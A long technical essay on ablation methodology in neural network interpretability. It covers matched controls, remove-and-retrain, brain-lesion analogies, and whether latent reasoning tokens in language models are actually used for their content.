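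The shuffled null and mean ablation could also do equal damage for different reasons. The shuffled null keeps the original output and adds a disturbance, while mean ablation removes the output's variation. The first could do damage through the disturbance and the second through lost content, with the amounts matching by coincidence. That is less likely here because the two kinds of damage rose and fell together across the blocks, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

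The null can also reduce performance much more than the ablation does. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, mean ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled null a drop of 10.1, which may be because shuffling put large values in places that normally hold small ones. Flipping signs avoids this, but it matches the real ablation wherever the sign stays the same, so it is a weaker contrast. In MambaVision, both nulls gave nearly the same average.

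Replacing an activation with its value from another image avoids unusual values, but the change doesn't match the ablation in size. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw's difference from the mean, so the change is typically about $\sqrt{2}$ (1.4) times as large as with mean replacement. Values from other images did 0.18 points more damage than means on average, and the two methods gave almost identical rankings of the blocks. No replacement here matches the ablation in both size and distribution, so it helps to try more than one.

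A single random shuffle isn't enough to estimate the content effect. In the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle gave an effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.

### Matching a joint ablation

Content mattered far more when the study ablated whole groups of blocks. Replacing all six attention blocks with their means lowered performance by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from replacing each block separately. Replacing the six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.90 points, nearly four times the corresponding sum.

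A matched control for a group of blocks has to preserve how their individual changes combine. If two blocks each add the change (2, 0), the total has a length of 4. If the control shuffles them separately, it may add (2, 0) and (0, 2), for a total length of only about 2.8. The study therefore also used one shuffle for all the blocks in each stage, which keeps the changes aligned. This control reduced performance by 7.81 points for the attention blocks and 1.80 for the Mamba blocks, far less than the real ablations did. So the size and alignment of the changes can't explain the collapse, and the blocks together seem to carry content that the network can do without when it loses only one block at a time.

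Alignment explained most of the extra damage for pairs of neighbouring blocks. The study tested the four pairs that interacted most strongly, and the real ablation compounded clearly more than the aligned control in only one of them. A researcher using separate shuffles would have mistaken much of the extra damage for a sign of shared content.

The study also tested whether the Mamba blocks need to adapt their calculation to the image. It froze the input-dependent settings at their averages over images, with a separate average for each position. Freezing them in all six blocks lowered the score by 0.79 points, about 20% of the drop from ablating the blocks completely. That small loss could mean that the adaptation matters little, or that freezing doesn't remove it properly.

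A language model built from Mamba blocks served as a positive control. It read 256 random tokens twice, so it could predict the second copy only by remembering the first. Before freezing, its loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first. (A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms.) Freezing one of the three settings at its position averages cut this advantage to 0.23 nats, while the loss on the first copy stayed at about 12.7. The freeze therefore removed copying without making the model's predictions worse in general. Freezing all three settings was a less clean test because it also raised the loss on the first copy to 13.29.

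### Other components and unrelated tasks

Huang also tested whether the heads most important for copying mattered more than other heads. Huang chose the top five on half of the examples, then zeroed each one separately on the other half. This lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random from the whole model and 0.051 for heads drawn from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind lowered it as much as the chosen five.

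This control is easy to pass because Huang chose the five heads that did the most damage when zeroed, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). Zeroing the chosen heads was therefore almost certain to do more damage than zeroing random ones. The result shows that the ranking wasn't an accident of the examples used, but it doesn't explain why zeroing these heads does harm. The random heads also weren't matched to the chosen five for output size, so the chosen heads may do more damage simply because they write larger values or larger offsets. Huang notes that replacing the outputs with their means would be a natural further test.

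Testing the model on an unrelated task helps show how general the damage is. Huang used simple addition and found that zeroing the five heads in GPT-2 had a 0.139 nats larger effect on copying than on addition. The damage to addition was therefore about 0.27 nats, roughly two-thirds of the damage to copying. About 8% of random sets of heads produced at least as large a difference. When Huang repeated the experiment with more examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it. There is little evidence that these heads specifically support copying in GPT-2, although the difference between the tasks was clear in DistilGPT2.

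In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined several controls to study written reasoning. They split a model's activation into many features, most of them inactive on any given input. They found the features active both when the model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first, and removed those features from the direct run.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer, but removing the same number of unshared features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the total size of the change. Removing extra unshared features along with the shared ones added very little damage. These controls are good evidence that the effect doesn't come merely from the number of features removed or the size of the change.

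The controls don't establish that the effect comes from lost content. A feature that is active on nearly every input will usually be active in both runs, so the shared features may include some that work mainly as constant offsets. The unshared features used in the controls are less likely to include these. Replacing the shared features with their averages over many questions would test whether the effect comes from losing content or from losing the offsets.

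### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can hide the damage an ablation does to an unrelated task. GPT-2 answered 0.0% of Huang's addition problems correctly before any ablation, so accuracy could not fall. A researcher who relied on accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the ablation harmed copying but not addition. The log-probability of the right answer showed that the ablation had damaged addition too.

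The opposite problem occurs when accuracy is near its maximum. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right. Accuracy on this task can show a large loss but may miss a smaller, still substantial one that leaves the correct word ranked first. Because a model can sustain more general damage before it fails an easy task, researchers should choose an unrelated task about as difficult as the main one and measure performance on it with a continuous score.

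Continuous scores can also mislead. In MambaVision, freezing the adaptive settings at a single average in all the Mamba blocks lowered accuracy by 1.1 points but improved the average loss from 0.968 to 0.854. The intact model is underconfident, probably because its training rewarded cautious predictions. Freezing made it more confident, which improved the loss on images it still classified correctly. The study therefore also records the rank of the correct class. Scaling every logit by the same positive factor doesn't change this rank, so it helps to distinguish a change in confidence from a change in how the model ranks the classes.

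### The same displacement at two positions

A matched control can also be the same intervention at a neighbouring token. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how language models rate their confidence in their own answers. In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B read a trivia question, its earlier answer and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels. The researchers suspected that the model stores its confidence at the line break directly after the answer, before it reaches the request.

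One experiment replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which made the model choose the lowest confidence level. Restoring the original activation after layer 25 at only the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring it at only the next token recovered −1.4%, so confidence fell slightly further.

The researchers also measured how far replacing the answer had displaced the two activations. At both positions, the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed vectors was 0.999. Since the displacements were similar, they concluded that generic disturbance couldn't explain why the effects differed so much.

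But cosine similarity barely distinguishes activations in this model. The vectors for two unrelated questions at the same position usually have a similarity of at least 0.998, so a vector could score high even if its content had been completely replaced. The lengths of the vectors also changed by different amounts, with ratios of 0.94 at the line break and 0.98 at the next token. Together, the angles and lengths suggest displacements of roughly 7% and 5% of the vectors' length. These are similar but not equal, and distance is a poor guide to whether a change is harmful.

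A separate experiment is an exception to the paper's claim that all its interventions stay within natural variation. The researchers pushed activations along a direction that distinguishes high from low confidence. The stronger pushes at the line break gave similarities of 0.992 and 0.994, below the 0.998 that marks the lowest 5% of natural pairs. The weaker pushes stayed at 0.999 and also changed the model's confidence, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger ones.

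Even when displacement is equal, later parts of the model may be more sensitive to activations at the line break, whatever they contain. To address this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions with similar confidence ratings as a control, and between questions with high and low ratings in the main test. They used the same receiving questions in both conditions and matched the lengths of the questions and answers.

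Swaps between high and low confidence moved the rating towards that of the source question more than the control swaps did. This is much stronger evidence than the displacement measurements, because both kinds of swap insert an ordinary value from a different question at the same position, so general sensitivity to foreign content should affect them equally. The test shows that the activation carries information that influences the rating, but it doesn't fully separate confidence from everything associated with it, such as how familiar the question's subject is.

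Magistral Small writes out its reasoning first. Restoring or swapping its activation at the line break also changed the confidence rating, but replacing that activation with its mean had no more effect than making the same replacement at the next token. The written reasoning also contained information about confidence, especially near the end, so the model could probably get it from there. The information stored at the line break was enough to affect the rating, but the model didn't need it.

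### Retraining after removal

Letting the network adapt to the removal is another way to separate lost information from a changed operating regime. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced this approach, called remove-and-retrain, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to compare methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with average colours in both the training and test images, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. Removing pixels according to a good ranking should reduce accuracy faster than removing them at random.

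Their random control shows how misleading it can be to remove pixels without retraining. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. When they replaced a random 90% of pixels, the existing network scored 0.5%, while networks trained on such images scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels contained enough information for most of the original performance, but the existing network couldn't use it in that form.

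High accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the original network made little use of the missing pixels. Suppose J and K both carry the class of an input, and the original network uses only J. Replacing J with its mean lowers accuracy to 50%, but after retraining, the network can learn to use K and reach 100%. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model and that redundant inputs can hide a loss of information.

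Retraining is more informative when accuracy fails to recover. If no network could exceed 63.53% without certain pixels, a network that scores 76.68% must use information from them. Retraining only approximates that limit, because training may miss a better solution, but a persistent drop is still evidence that the original network used the missing information.

What we can conclude from recovered performance also depends on which layers we retrain. Suppose we hold an internal component at its mean. If we retrain only later layers, as Hassid and colleagues did when they trained new classifiers on models with averaged attention, recovery shows that the information was available from other activations. If we also retrain earlier layers, they can learn to pass the information through other components, so recovery shows only that the task can be learned without the original component.

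*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapted the method to text and dealt with redundancy by removing words in stages, retraining the model and re-ranking the remaining words after each stage. In the example above, a model retrained without J will rely on K, so K will rise to the top of the ranking, and accuracy will fall once both are removed.

The method also depends on what remains in the altered data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) draws on earlier work in which the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information the altered images still contain about their classes. This can include information in the pattern of removed pixels. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, it also adds a clue to the class, because the blank area has the shape of a bird and a new network can learn to recognise it.

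Researchers still use remove-and-retrain to compare importance rankings. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for instance, applies it to tabular income and credit data, replacing removed features with their training averages, to judge which features are useful for the task. Remove-and-retrain measures this more directly than it measures how one trained network works.

### Recovery after brain lesions

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they silence part of a brain. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting a drug that silences part of the motor cortex severely disrupted the movement, but rats with permanent lesions of the motor cortex, first tested 5 to 10 days later, could still perform it. One rat received both treatments. Its performance collapsed under the drug but was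 normal ten days after the lesion.

The researchers found the same pattern in zebra finches. Silencing a brain area called Nif made the birds' learned songs variable and unstructured. But birds that resumed singing two days after permanent Nif lesions produced nearly their old songs. They hadn't practised in between, so they couldn't have relearned them.

Recordings from four birds suggest why. Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which helps generate the song. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, activity in HVC dropped sharply and its pattern during singing changed. Both recovered over the following days, along with the song. In a simulation, HVC could recover if its neurons adjusted their own sensitivity after losing input from Nif.

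Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but doesn't need any essential information from it. This resembles a dependence on presence or operating regime. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere, which resembles a dependence on content.

Unlike these lesions, remove-and-retrain gives the network a great deal of practice at the task. Recovery without practice is better evidence that the rest of the system already had what it needed. A closer equivalent to the lesions in a neural network would be to adjust only the scales and offsets of later activations until they return to their normal averages, without using the task's answers. Mean ablation does a simple version of this at the ablated component by restoring its usual offset.

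Even recovery without an obvious period of relearning can be ambiguous. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, 2025) silenced the primary visual cortex of mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. Silencing it on occasional trials severely impaired the mice's performance. When the researchers silenced it throughout every session for six days, performance largely recovered on the first full day. The impairment came back when they returned to occasional silencing, so the recovery alone does not establish that the cortex had a permissive role.

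If another area had merely adjusted to the loss of input, that adjustment should have protected the mice's performance at first. The adjustment could have worn off between sessions, but then performance should also have dropped at the start of each session of continuous silencing, and it didn't. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task but can switch to other areas when it is unavailable, much as a network can use a backup after ablation.

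Lesions of a brain area that processes touch served as a matched control for surgery. They affected performance on the visual task much less than lesions of the visual cortex did, so the operation alone couldn't explain the impairment. The light used for silencing was also tested separately, and it had no effect on mice whose neurons hadn't been made sensitive to it.

Lesioning two brain areas together can reveal that one backs up the other, just as joint ablations can in a model. *Methods matter*, a guide to temporary and permanent lesions, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements in monkeys and other primates. Losing either area impairs these movements only briefly, but losing both has a lasting effect. Recovery after the first lesion therefore doesn't show that the missing area had no role.

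### From patterns of results to conclusions

The table assumes that the code ablates the intended component. "Harmful" means a clear loss on a score with room to fall.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Zeros are harmful, but means and other inputs' values are not | The task needs a suitable constant, with no sign that it needs the content |
| Means are harmful, but values from random other inputs are not | The task needs an ordinary value, whichever input it came from |
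| Means and other inputs' values reduce performance to about chance, while equally large random changes do little | Good evidence that the model uses the content |
| Ablation and equally large random changes do the same damage | The place is sensitive to disturbance; whether the content matters remains open |
| Performance falls well below chance | Something besides deletion is at work; the model may also use the content |
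| Another input's value produces that input's answer, while values from inputs with the same answer change little | Good evidence that the activation carries information the model can use, but not of how much the model depends on it |
| Restoring the correct value helps, but removing it from the intact model does no harm | The information is sufficient to affect the answer, and another copy or route is probably available |
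| Separate ablations are harmless, but a joint ablation does far more damage than an aligned, equally large control | The components probably carry important content together |
| The main task suffers and an unrelated task does not | Evidence against general damage if the tasks are equally sensitive; otherwise, it settles nothing |
| No replacement is harmful, and a positive control works | No sign that the task needs this component, though it may have a backup |
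| No replacement is harmful, but there is no positive control or the score is at its floor or ceiling | Nothing |
| Performance recovers after retraining | The task can be learned without the component; whether the original model used it remains open |
| Performance stays low after thorough retraining | The original model probably used information that the remaining inputs or components can't supply |

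## Whether latent reasoning tokens are used for their content

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps before answering. In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors instead of words from one intermediate step to the next. To test whether these vectors act as a scratchpad that holds the model's working, researchers have overwritten them in several systems. The results depend heavily on what the vectors were replaced with.

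### From words to vectors

Suppose the question is "A shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 10. How many are left?" A model that reasons in words might write "4 × 6 = 24", take this as input, and then write "24 − 10 = 14". For each word, it computes a vector at the current position, turns the vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and picks a word. Only the chosen word becomes the input at the next position.

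Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the choice of a word. It feeds the last layer's vector at one position straight in as the input at the next, as if it were the embedding of a word:

$$z_k = h_{k-1}$$

Here $z_k$ is the input at the $k$-th latent position and $h_{k-1}$ is the last layer's vector at the position before it. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to words and answers. The vectors are called latent tokens, or latents. Kshirsagar (2026) explains in *The Weight of Silence* that part of their appeal is that a vector doesn't have to commit to one word, so it could in principle hold several possible next steps at once. Latent reasoning also takes less computation because it uses fewer tokens. In one set of maths tests discussed below, written solutions averaged 127 tokens, while the latent methods used 32 or fewer in most cases.

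### Four explanations of a gain

Seddik and Fard (2026) point out in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* that claims about latents usually concern their content, while published results mostly measure accuracy and the number of tokens. If a model with latents becomes more accurate, their content may be the reason, but there are at least three other explanations. The extra positions give the model more computation before it answers. A block of tokens in a fixed place may act as a cue that the answer comes next. And training with latents may improve the model's weights, so that it would do better even without the latents.

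| Source of the gain | Latents from another input | Latents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Gain lost | Gain lost |
| Extra computation | Gain kept | Gain lost |
| Position cue | Gain kept | Gain lost |
| Effects of training | Gain kept | Gain kept |

The predictions in the table hold only if the replacement does no other damage. Researchers could vary the number of latents to distinguish extra computation from a position cue, since a cue should work about as well with one latent as with thirty.

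Latents can't contain any information that the input lacks, because the model computes them from the input. They can only save computation, for example by storing an intermediate result such as 24. A model that still has access to the question when it answers may therefore be able to recompute the result without using the latents.

### The Token Replacement Test

*Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) proposes a standard set of replacements called the Token Replacement Test. The test keeps the question, image and number of tokens the same, and overwrites the latents with zeros, random vectors, copies of the first latent, or the correct content where researchers know it. Another option is distribution-matched noise, which has the same average and spread as real latents.

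Their main experiments used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each question showed three, four or five marked points in an image and asked which was closest to the camera. There were 372 questions, and guessing would score about 26%. Before answering, the model described the depth of the scene, either with discrete tokens from a fixed list or with continuous vectors. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

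| Depth tokens | 100 discrete tokens | 4 continuous tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.24% | 68.55% |
| Correct | 80.64% | 67.74% |
| Random | 51.34% | 67.20% |
| One fixed token throughout | 58.87% | – |
| The first token repeated | – | 68.01% |

The model clearly uses the content of the discrete tokens. The best evidence is that accuracy rose to 80.64% with correct tokens, since merely disturbing the model would be very unlikely to improve its answers. The fall to 51.34% with random tokens probably overstates how much the model depends on the content, because random tokens describe a false scene and can mislead it. Accuracy was 58.87% with a fixed token, which is less misleading, and the same for a version of the model that had learned to answer without any depth tokens.

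By contrast, when random vectors replaced the continuous tokens, the model answered only five fewer of the 372 questions correctly, and only two fewer in a second run. It kept about 86% of its gain over the version without depth tokens, so the content of the continuous tokens can't explain most of that gain. This experiment doesn't show what does. Some of the gain may come from writing a short rationale, which the other versions did, while the version without depth tokens had learned to give only an answer.

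Qwen's four continuous tokens divide the scene into a two-by-two grid, which may be too coarse to show which of two nearby points is closer. Correct tokens might then be little help even to a model that reads them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that models can use discrete tokens but not continuous ones. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim discrete tokens are better in general.

A larger model, LLaVA-13B, used 64 continuous tokens, which reduces this problem, but giving it the correct tokens still let it answer only one more question correctly. However, it scored 74.46% with its own continuous tokens, while the version without any scored 76.68%, so there was no gain to explain. The listed training settings also give zero weight to this model's depth-prediction loss, so it may never have learned to put depth information in its own tokens, although the correct tokens did contain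 it.

### Noise of the wrong size

Zhang and colleagues also tested three systems built by other researchers. One, CoVT, produces a short series of continuous tokens that condense the outputs of specialised vision models. Zhang and colleagues tested CoVT on CV-Bench, a set of questions about images whose 2D part covers topics such as position and whose 3D part covers depth and distance.

| CoVT's tokens | CV-Bench-2D | CV-Bench-3D |
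|---|---|---|
| Its own | 76.26% | 80.83% |
| The first token repeated | 76.26% | 80.83% |
| Distribution-matched noise | 74.65% | 79.17% |
| Zeros | 58.97% | 69.00% |
| Plain noise | 21.39% | 19.00% |

Zeros, plain noise and matched noise all erase whatever the tokens held. Plain noise caused a collapse, while matched noise lowered accuracy by less than two points, so lost information can't explain the difference. The two kinds of noise differ in scale and spread, which suggests that plain noise caused the collapse by pushing the model outside its normal operating regime. The 19% score on 3D questions under plain noise supports this, because those questions offer two answers and a model that had only lost the information would score about 50%.

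Normalisation may be responsible. If, for example, the entries of the plain noise were 50 times larger than those of a normal token embedding, normalisation would shrink the outputs that later components add at that position to almost nothing.

Distance from the original vector again does not explain the damage. Matched noise typically moves a token about 1.4 times as far as replacing it with zeros does, yet the noise was far less harmful.

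The result also may not be evidence about content, because the replacements in CoVT act on the input embeddings of placeholder tokens, which mark where the visual thoughts go. A placeholder normally has the same embedding for every image. If that is true here, the embeddings held no information about the image, and the model would form its visual thoughts in later layers, which could still read the image after the replacement. The experiment would then be evidence about the operating regime but not about whether CoVT uses the content of its thoughts.

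This may also be why repeating the first token changed nothing. If the tokens share one embedding, copying the first over the rest leaves them as they were. Even when the tokens differ, a first latent computed after the model has read the whole question may already contain everything the answer needs, and repeating it keeps that content. The replacement tests whether the model needs several different tokens rather than whether it uses their content.

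Mirage, another of the three systems, reuses its hidden states as visual thoughts. On a planning task, it scored 76.25% with its own latents, 74.75% with random ones and 51.50% with zeros, so again lost content can't explain the damage from zeros. On the depth questions, it scored 26.08% with its own latents, which is no better than guessing, and 8.06% with zeros. Zhang and colleagues interpret this drop as greater sensitivity, but since the intact model showed no ability to judge depth, the drop probably reflects answers that the scoring program couldn't read and counted as wrong. In the third system, Mull-Tokens, no replacement, including zeros, changed accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

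### A slot the model needs and a slot it ignores

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, ran similar interventions on models that solve maths word problems. Two existing systems learn from written solutions that have been turned into images. Render-of-Thought (RoT) produces 32 continuous vectors that resemble an image encoder's output for the solution. DLR chooses its latents from a finite list of codes instead. The third system, CALR, is the paper's own. The table gives accuracy on 300 problems:

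| What the answering stage receives | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its own latents | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| The question and another problem's latents | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| The question and one fixed set of latents | 43.0% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| The question and random vectors of matched length | 1.0% | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| The question alone | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Its own latents alone | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |

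RoT does just as well when every problem gets the same latents, so it doesn't rely on what they encode about a particular problem. It fails completely without latents, and it also fails with random vectors of normal length, so it does need ordinary latents in those positions. Matching the scale is therefore not enough for RoT, although it is for CoVT.

RoT may still benefit from computation at the latent positions. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, it scored 37.8%, compared with 26.2% for a model trained to answer directly. Even after the vectors entering those positions are replaced, later layers can still use information from the question to compute there. Researchers could test whether the model relies on this computation by replacing the activations at those positions in every layer with activations from another problem. If accuracy fell towards the level of guessing, but didn't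 fall when the activations came from a problem with the same solution, the model would be using what it computes at those positions.

DLR hardly responds to anything done to its latents, because its answering stage reads the question directly. Without the question, its accuracy falls to 1%. Giving the model another problem's latents changes about 7% of its answers but leaves its accuracy the same.

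Wei and colleagues attribute both results to how these systems are trained. The training rewards correct answers from a model that has access to both the question and the latents, so the model can get the full reward by using the question and ignoring whatever differs between one problem's latents and another's. A second part of the training may push the latents to describe the solution, but nothing requires the answering stage to use that description.

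### Training a model to depend on its latents

CALR removes the shortcut by hiding the question:

1. A compressor turns images of correct written solutions into 32 vectors, and a reader learns to recover the answer and the solution from these vectors without seeing the question.
2. With the reader fixed, the main model learns to produce 32 vectors from the question. It succeeds only if the reader can answer from the vectors alone.
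3. The main model then learns to produce the vectors in four blocks of eight, with later blocks building on earlier ones. In half of the training steps for the later blocks, it can't see the question.
4. In the final version, the same model also gives the answer. It can see the question again at this stage, but training still hides it some of the time.

The resulting latents behave very differently under intervention. Replacing them with another problem's latents reduces accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the right question is still in the model's context. Hiding the question reduces accuracy by only 2.4 points. Together, these results are good evidence that the answer comes from the latents' content. Each result would be weaker evidence alone, because the replacement might reduce accuracy merely by disturbing the model, and hiding the question doesn't show what the model does when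 the question is also available.

The fixed reader also does better when the latents have correct content. It answered 96.7% of problems correctly from latents made from the correct solution, 62.5% from latents the model produced itself, and 0.5% from a blank page. The model's ability to produce good latents therefore limits the system.

The drop to 1.4% doesn't measure how useful the latents are, since another problem's latents point to a wrong answer. The paper reports that 1.3% of the model's answers stayed the same, but not how often the model gave the other problem's answer, which would be informative.

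A more precise experiment tested whether later latents use the result of an earlier step. In the problem about pens, the first step gives 24 and the answer is 24 − 10 = 14. Another problem might have 5 × 4 = 20 as its first step and 20 − 6 = 14 as its answer. If later latents use the earlier result, replacing the 24 with the 20 in the pen problem should change the model's answer to 20 − 10 = 10. The answer to both original problems is 14, so the model couldn't produce 10 just by copying an answer.

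Wei and colleagues chose pairs of problems like these. They replaced the second block of latents with the other problem's second block while the model produced the third and fourth. They then gave the reader the original first two blocks and the new last two. The predicted answer appeared in 75.0% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80.0% in another. When they changed the second block only in what the reader received, without regenerating the later blocks, the predicted answer appeared in 0.8% of cases in both sets. As a control, they used blocks from problems with the same first result but a different answer. The model then kept its original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, the same as when they wrote the original block back.

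This is among the strongest evidence that any latent reasoning model uses the content of its latents, because the test predicts a specific new answer and includes a control with an equally foreign value. It also suggests that the steps build on one another. An earlier version of CALR, which had learned to produce all its latents at once, showed no such dependence, since replacing the earlier blocks while it produced the later ones changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

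CALR's accuracy on the full test set was 63.8%, still well below the 81.2% of a model that reasons in words. A high score doesn't by itself show whether a model uses its latents. A version of DLR with additional reinforcement learning nearly matched CALR at 63.3%, but the paper reports interventions only on the version without that training.

### Swapping latents in Coconut

Researchers have found little sign that Coconut depends on the content of its latents. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four language models to reason in words or with five latents, then swapped the reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

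| Model | Words, own | Words, swapped | Latents, own | Latents, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Replacing a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another question cut accuracy sharply, which shows that the method can detect reasoning that a model relies on. This swap may exaggerate the effect, because the other question's reasoning can name a particular option. Two of the models fell to about 25%, as we would expect if they followed the other question's reasoning to one of four options. Swapping latent tokens lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points, although it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

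The choice of task limits what we can conclude from this. The models had learned to use latents on logic puzzles, but many MMLU questions test knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning, so the latents may not have been useful there. Swapping latents on the logic puzzles would be a fairer test of whether the models use latents to reason.

The study also shifted the models' internal vectors in a direction meant to make them comply with harmful requests. This worked in 12–58% of cases when applied to written reasoning and in at most 10% when applied to latents. But the models used only five latents, and written reasoning usually has many more tokens, so the two interventions probably weren't equal in size.

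### Silent thoughts in chess

Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves with the help of four latents, and then improved it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal and good moves. The table shows the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions, before and after the reinforcement learning:

| Latents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48% | 58% |
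| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matched length | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Removed, with padding in their place | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Kshirsagar's model played about as many legal moves when random vectors replaced its latents, and nearly as many with no latents at all. Testing only zeros would have made the latents seem essential. In a larger test of the later model, on 1,000 positions, removing the latents reduced performance slightly but detectably, while replacing them with the average vector or random vectors still made no detectable difference.

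RoT and the chess model both perform as well with a constant as with their own latents. Removing the latents entirely makes RoT fail, so it needs something ordinary in those positions. The same removal barely affects the chess model, which mostly doesn't need the positions at all.

Normalisation may explain why replacing a latent token with zeros hurts performance so much more than removing its position. It scales up the small amount that the first components add to the zero vector, which gives later components an input unlike any in training. Removing the position avoids this.

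Kshirsagar concludes that the benefit of latent reasoning here comes from how training changed the model's weights. The results fit that explanation, but two features of the experiment make it hard to generalise. The latents replaced only two of the five sections of reasoning that the model had originally learned to write. It still wrote the other three before choosing a move, so it could work out in words anything it lost from the latents. The model also found the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as choosing legal moves at random would, so this test couldn't show whether latents would help a stronger player choose between good moves.

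### Reasoning that researchers can decode

Other recent work finds a good deal of reasoning content in latents. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared latents from Coconut and a related method with the vectors a model computes when it writes its reasoning out, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map could turn one into the other fairly well, raising their cosine similarity by 0.61. When they passed latents through the model's output layer, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

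From this they conclude that latents are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. One reason for caution is that the model computes both from the same question, so vectors that recorded only the question's subject and numbers would also resemble the written reasoning to some extent. A better baseline would predict the written steps from the model's vectors for the question alone.

Chang and colleagues also intervened on the latents, and their results are closer to those of the sceptical studies than their conclusion suggests:

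| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the latents | 10.7% |
| Transplant another question's latents | 2.5% |
| Turn one latent towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust one latent to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Transplant another question's written reasoning | 95.0% |

Transplanting latents changed fewer answers than removing them did, which suggests that the model's answers depend more on whether latents are present than on which question they came from. If the transplants had no systematic effect, we would expect about half of them to move the model toward the other question's answer by chance. The paper reports that 48.3% did, and on that basis describes the transplants as transferring a reasoning plan.

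The two targeted edits changed more answers, so the model does respond to the content of those positions. However, the researchers chose both edits for their likely effect on the answer. Like the optimised directions in patching experiments, these edits show that a suitable vector can influence the model, but they don't show that the model's own vectors normally do.

### Why decodable content can go unused

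DLR is the clearest example of content that researchers can read but the model doesn't use. Wei and colleagues turned each system's latents back into text and counted how many of the correct solution's arithmetic steps appeared in it. As a control, they compared the same text with the solution to a different problem.

| System | Steps recovered, same problem | Steps recovered, different problem | Accuracy with another problem's latents |
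|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 1% | 1% | 42.0%, from 43.0% |
| DLR | 53% | 13% | 53.0%, from 53.0% |
| CALR | 74% | 7% | 1.4%, from 64.3% |

DLR's latents contain about half of the reasoning steps, far more than chance would explain, but replacing the latents with those from another problem does not change the model's accuracy.

A decoder can read a value from a latent even if the model doesn't use that value. Suppose a model's latent for the problem about pens encodes the number 24, and its answering stage works out 4 × 6 − 10 from the question. A decoder will read the 24 correctly every time, but if we replace it with 20, the answer will still be 14, because the answering stage doesn't use the latent. We can learn what information is available in a vector by decoding it, but we have to intervene to find out whether later stages use that information. Latents can easily contain unused information,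 because one part of the training can shape what they contain while another rewards answers that the model can get from the question.

Content that a model does not normally use may still serve as a backup. For example, DLR's answering stage might use its latents if the question were harder to read. But hiding the question completely reduced DLR's accuracy to 1%, so the latents alone were not enough to answer it, at least without further training.

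Latents aren't necessarily empty when a decoder finds nothing in them. The decoding scores favour CALR because it learned to produce latents that this decoder could read, and RoT did not. RoT's latents may contain reasoning in a form that the decoder can't recognise. The swap results don't have this weakness, since they depend only on how RoT itself responds.

Seddik and Fard measure use more directly by asking whether a latent can stand in for the written reasoning it replaces. They let a model write out its reasoning, replace part of the text with a latent, and measure how far its predictions for the final words move, using KL divergence. Their score is

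$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{latent}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{nothing}}}$$

where the lower figure is the divergence when they remove the text and put nothing in its place. If that is 0.8 and the latent reduces it to 0.2, the latent recovers 75% of what the text contributed. A score near 0 means that the latent is no better than nothing.

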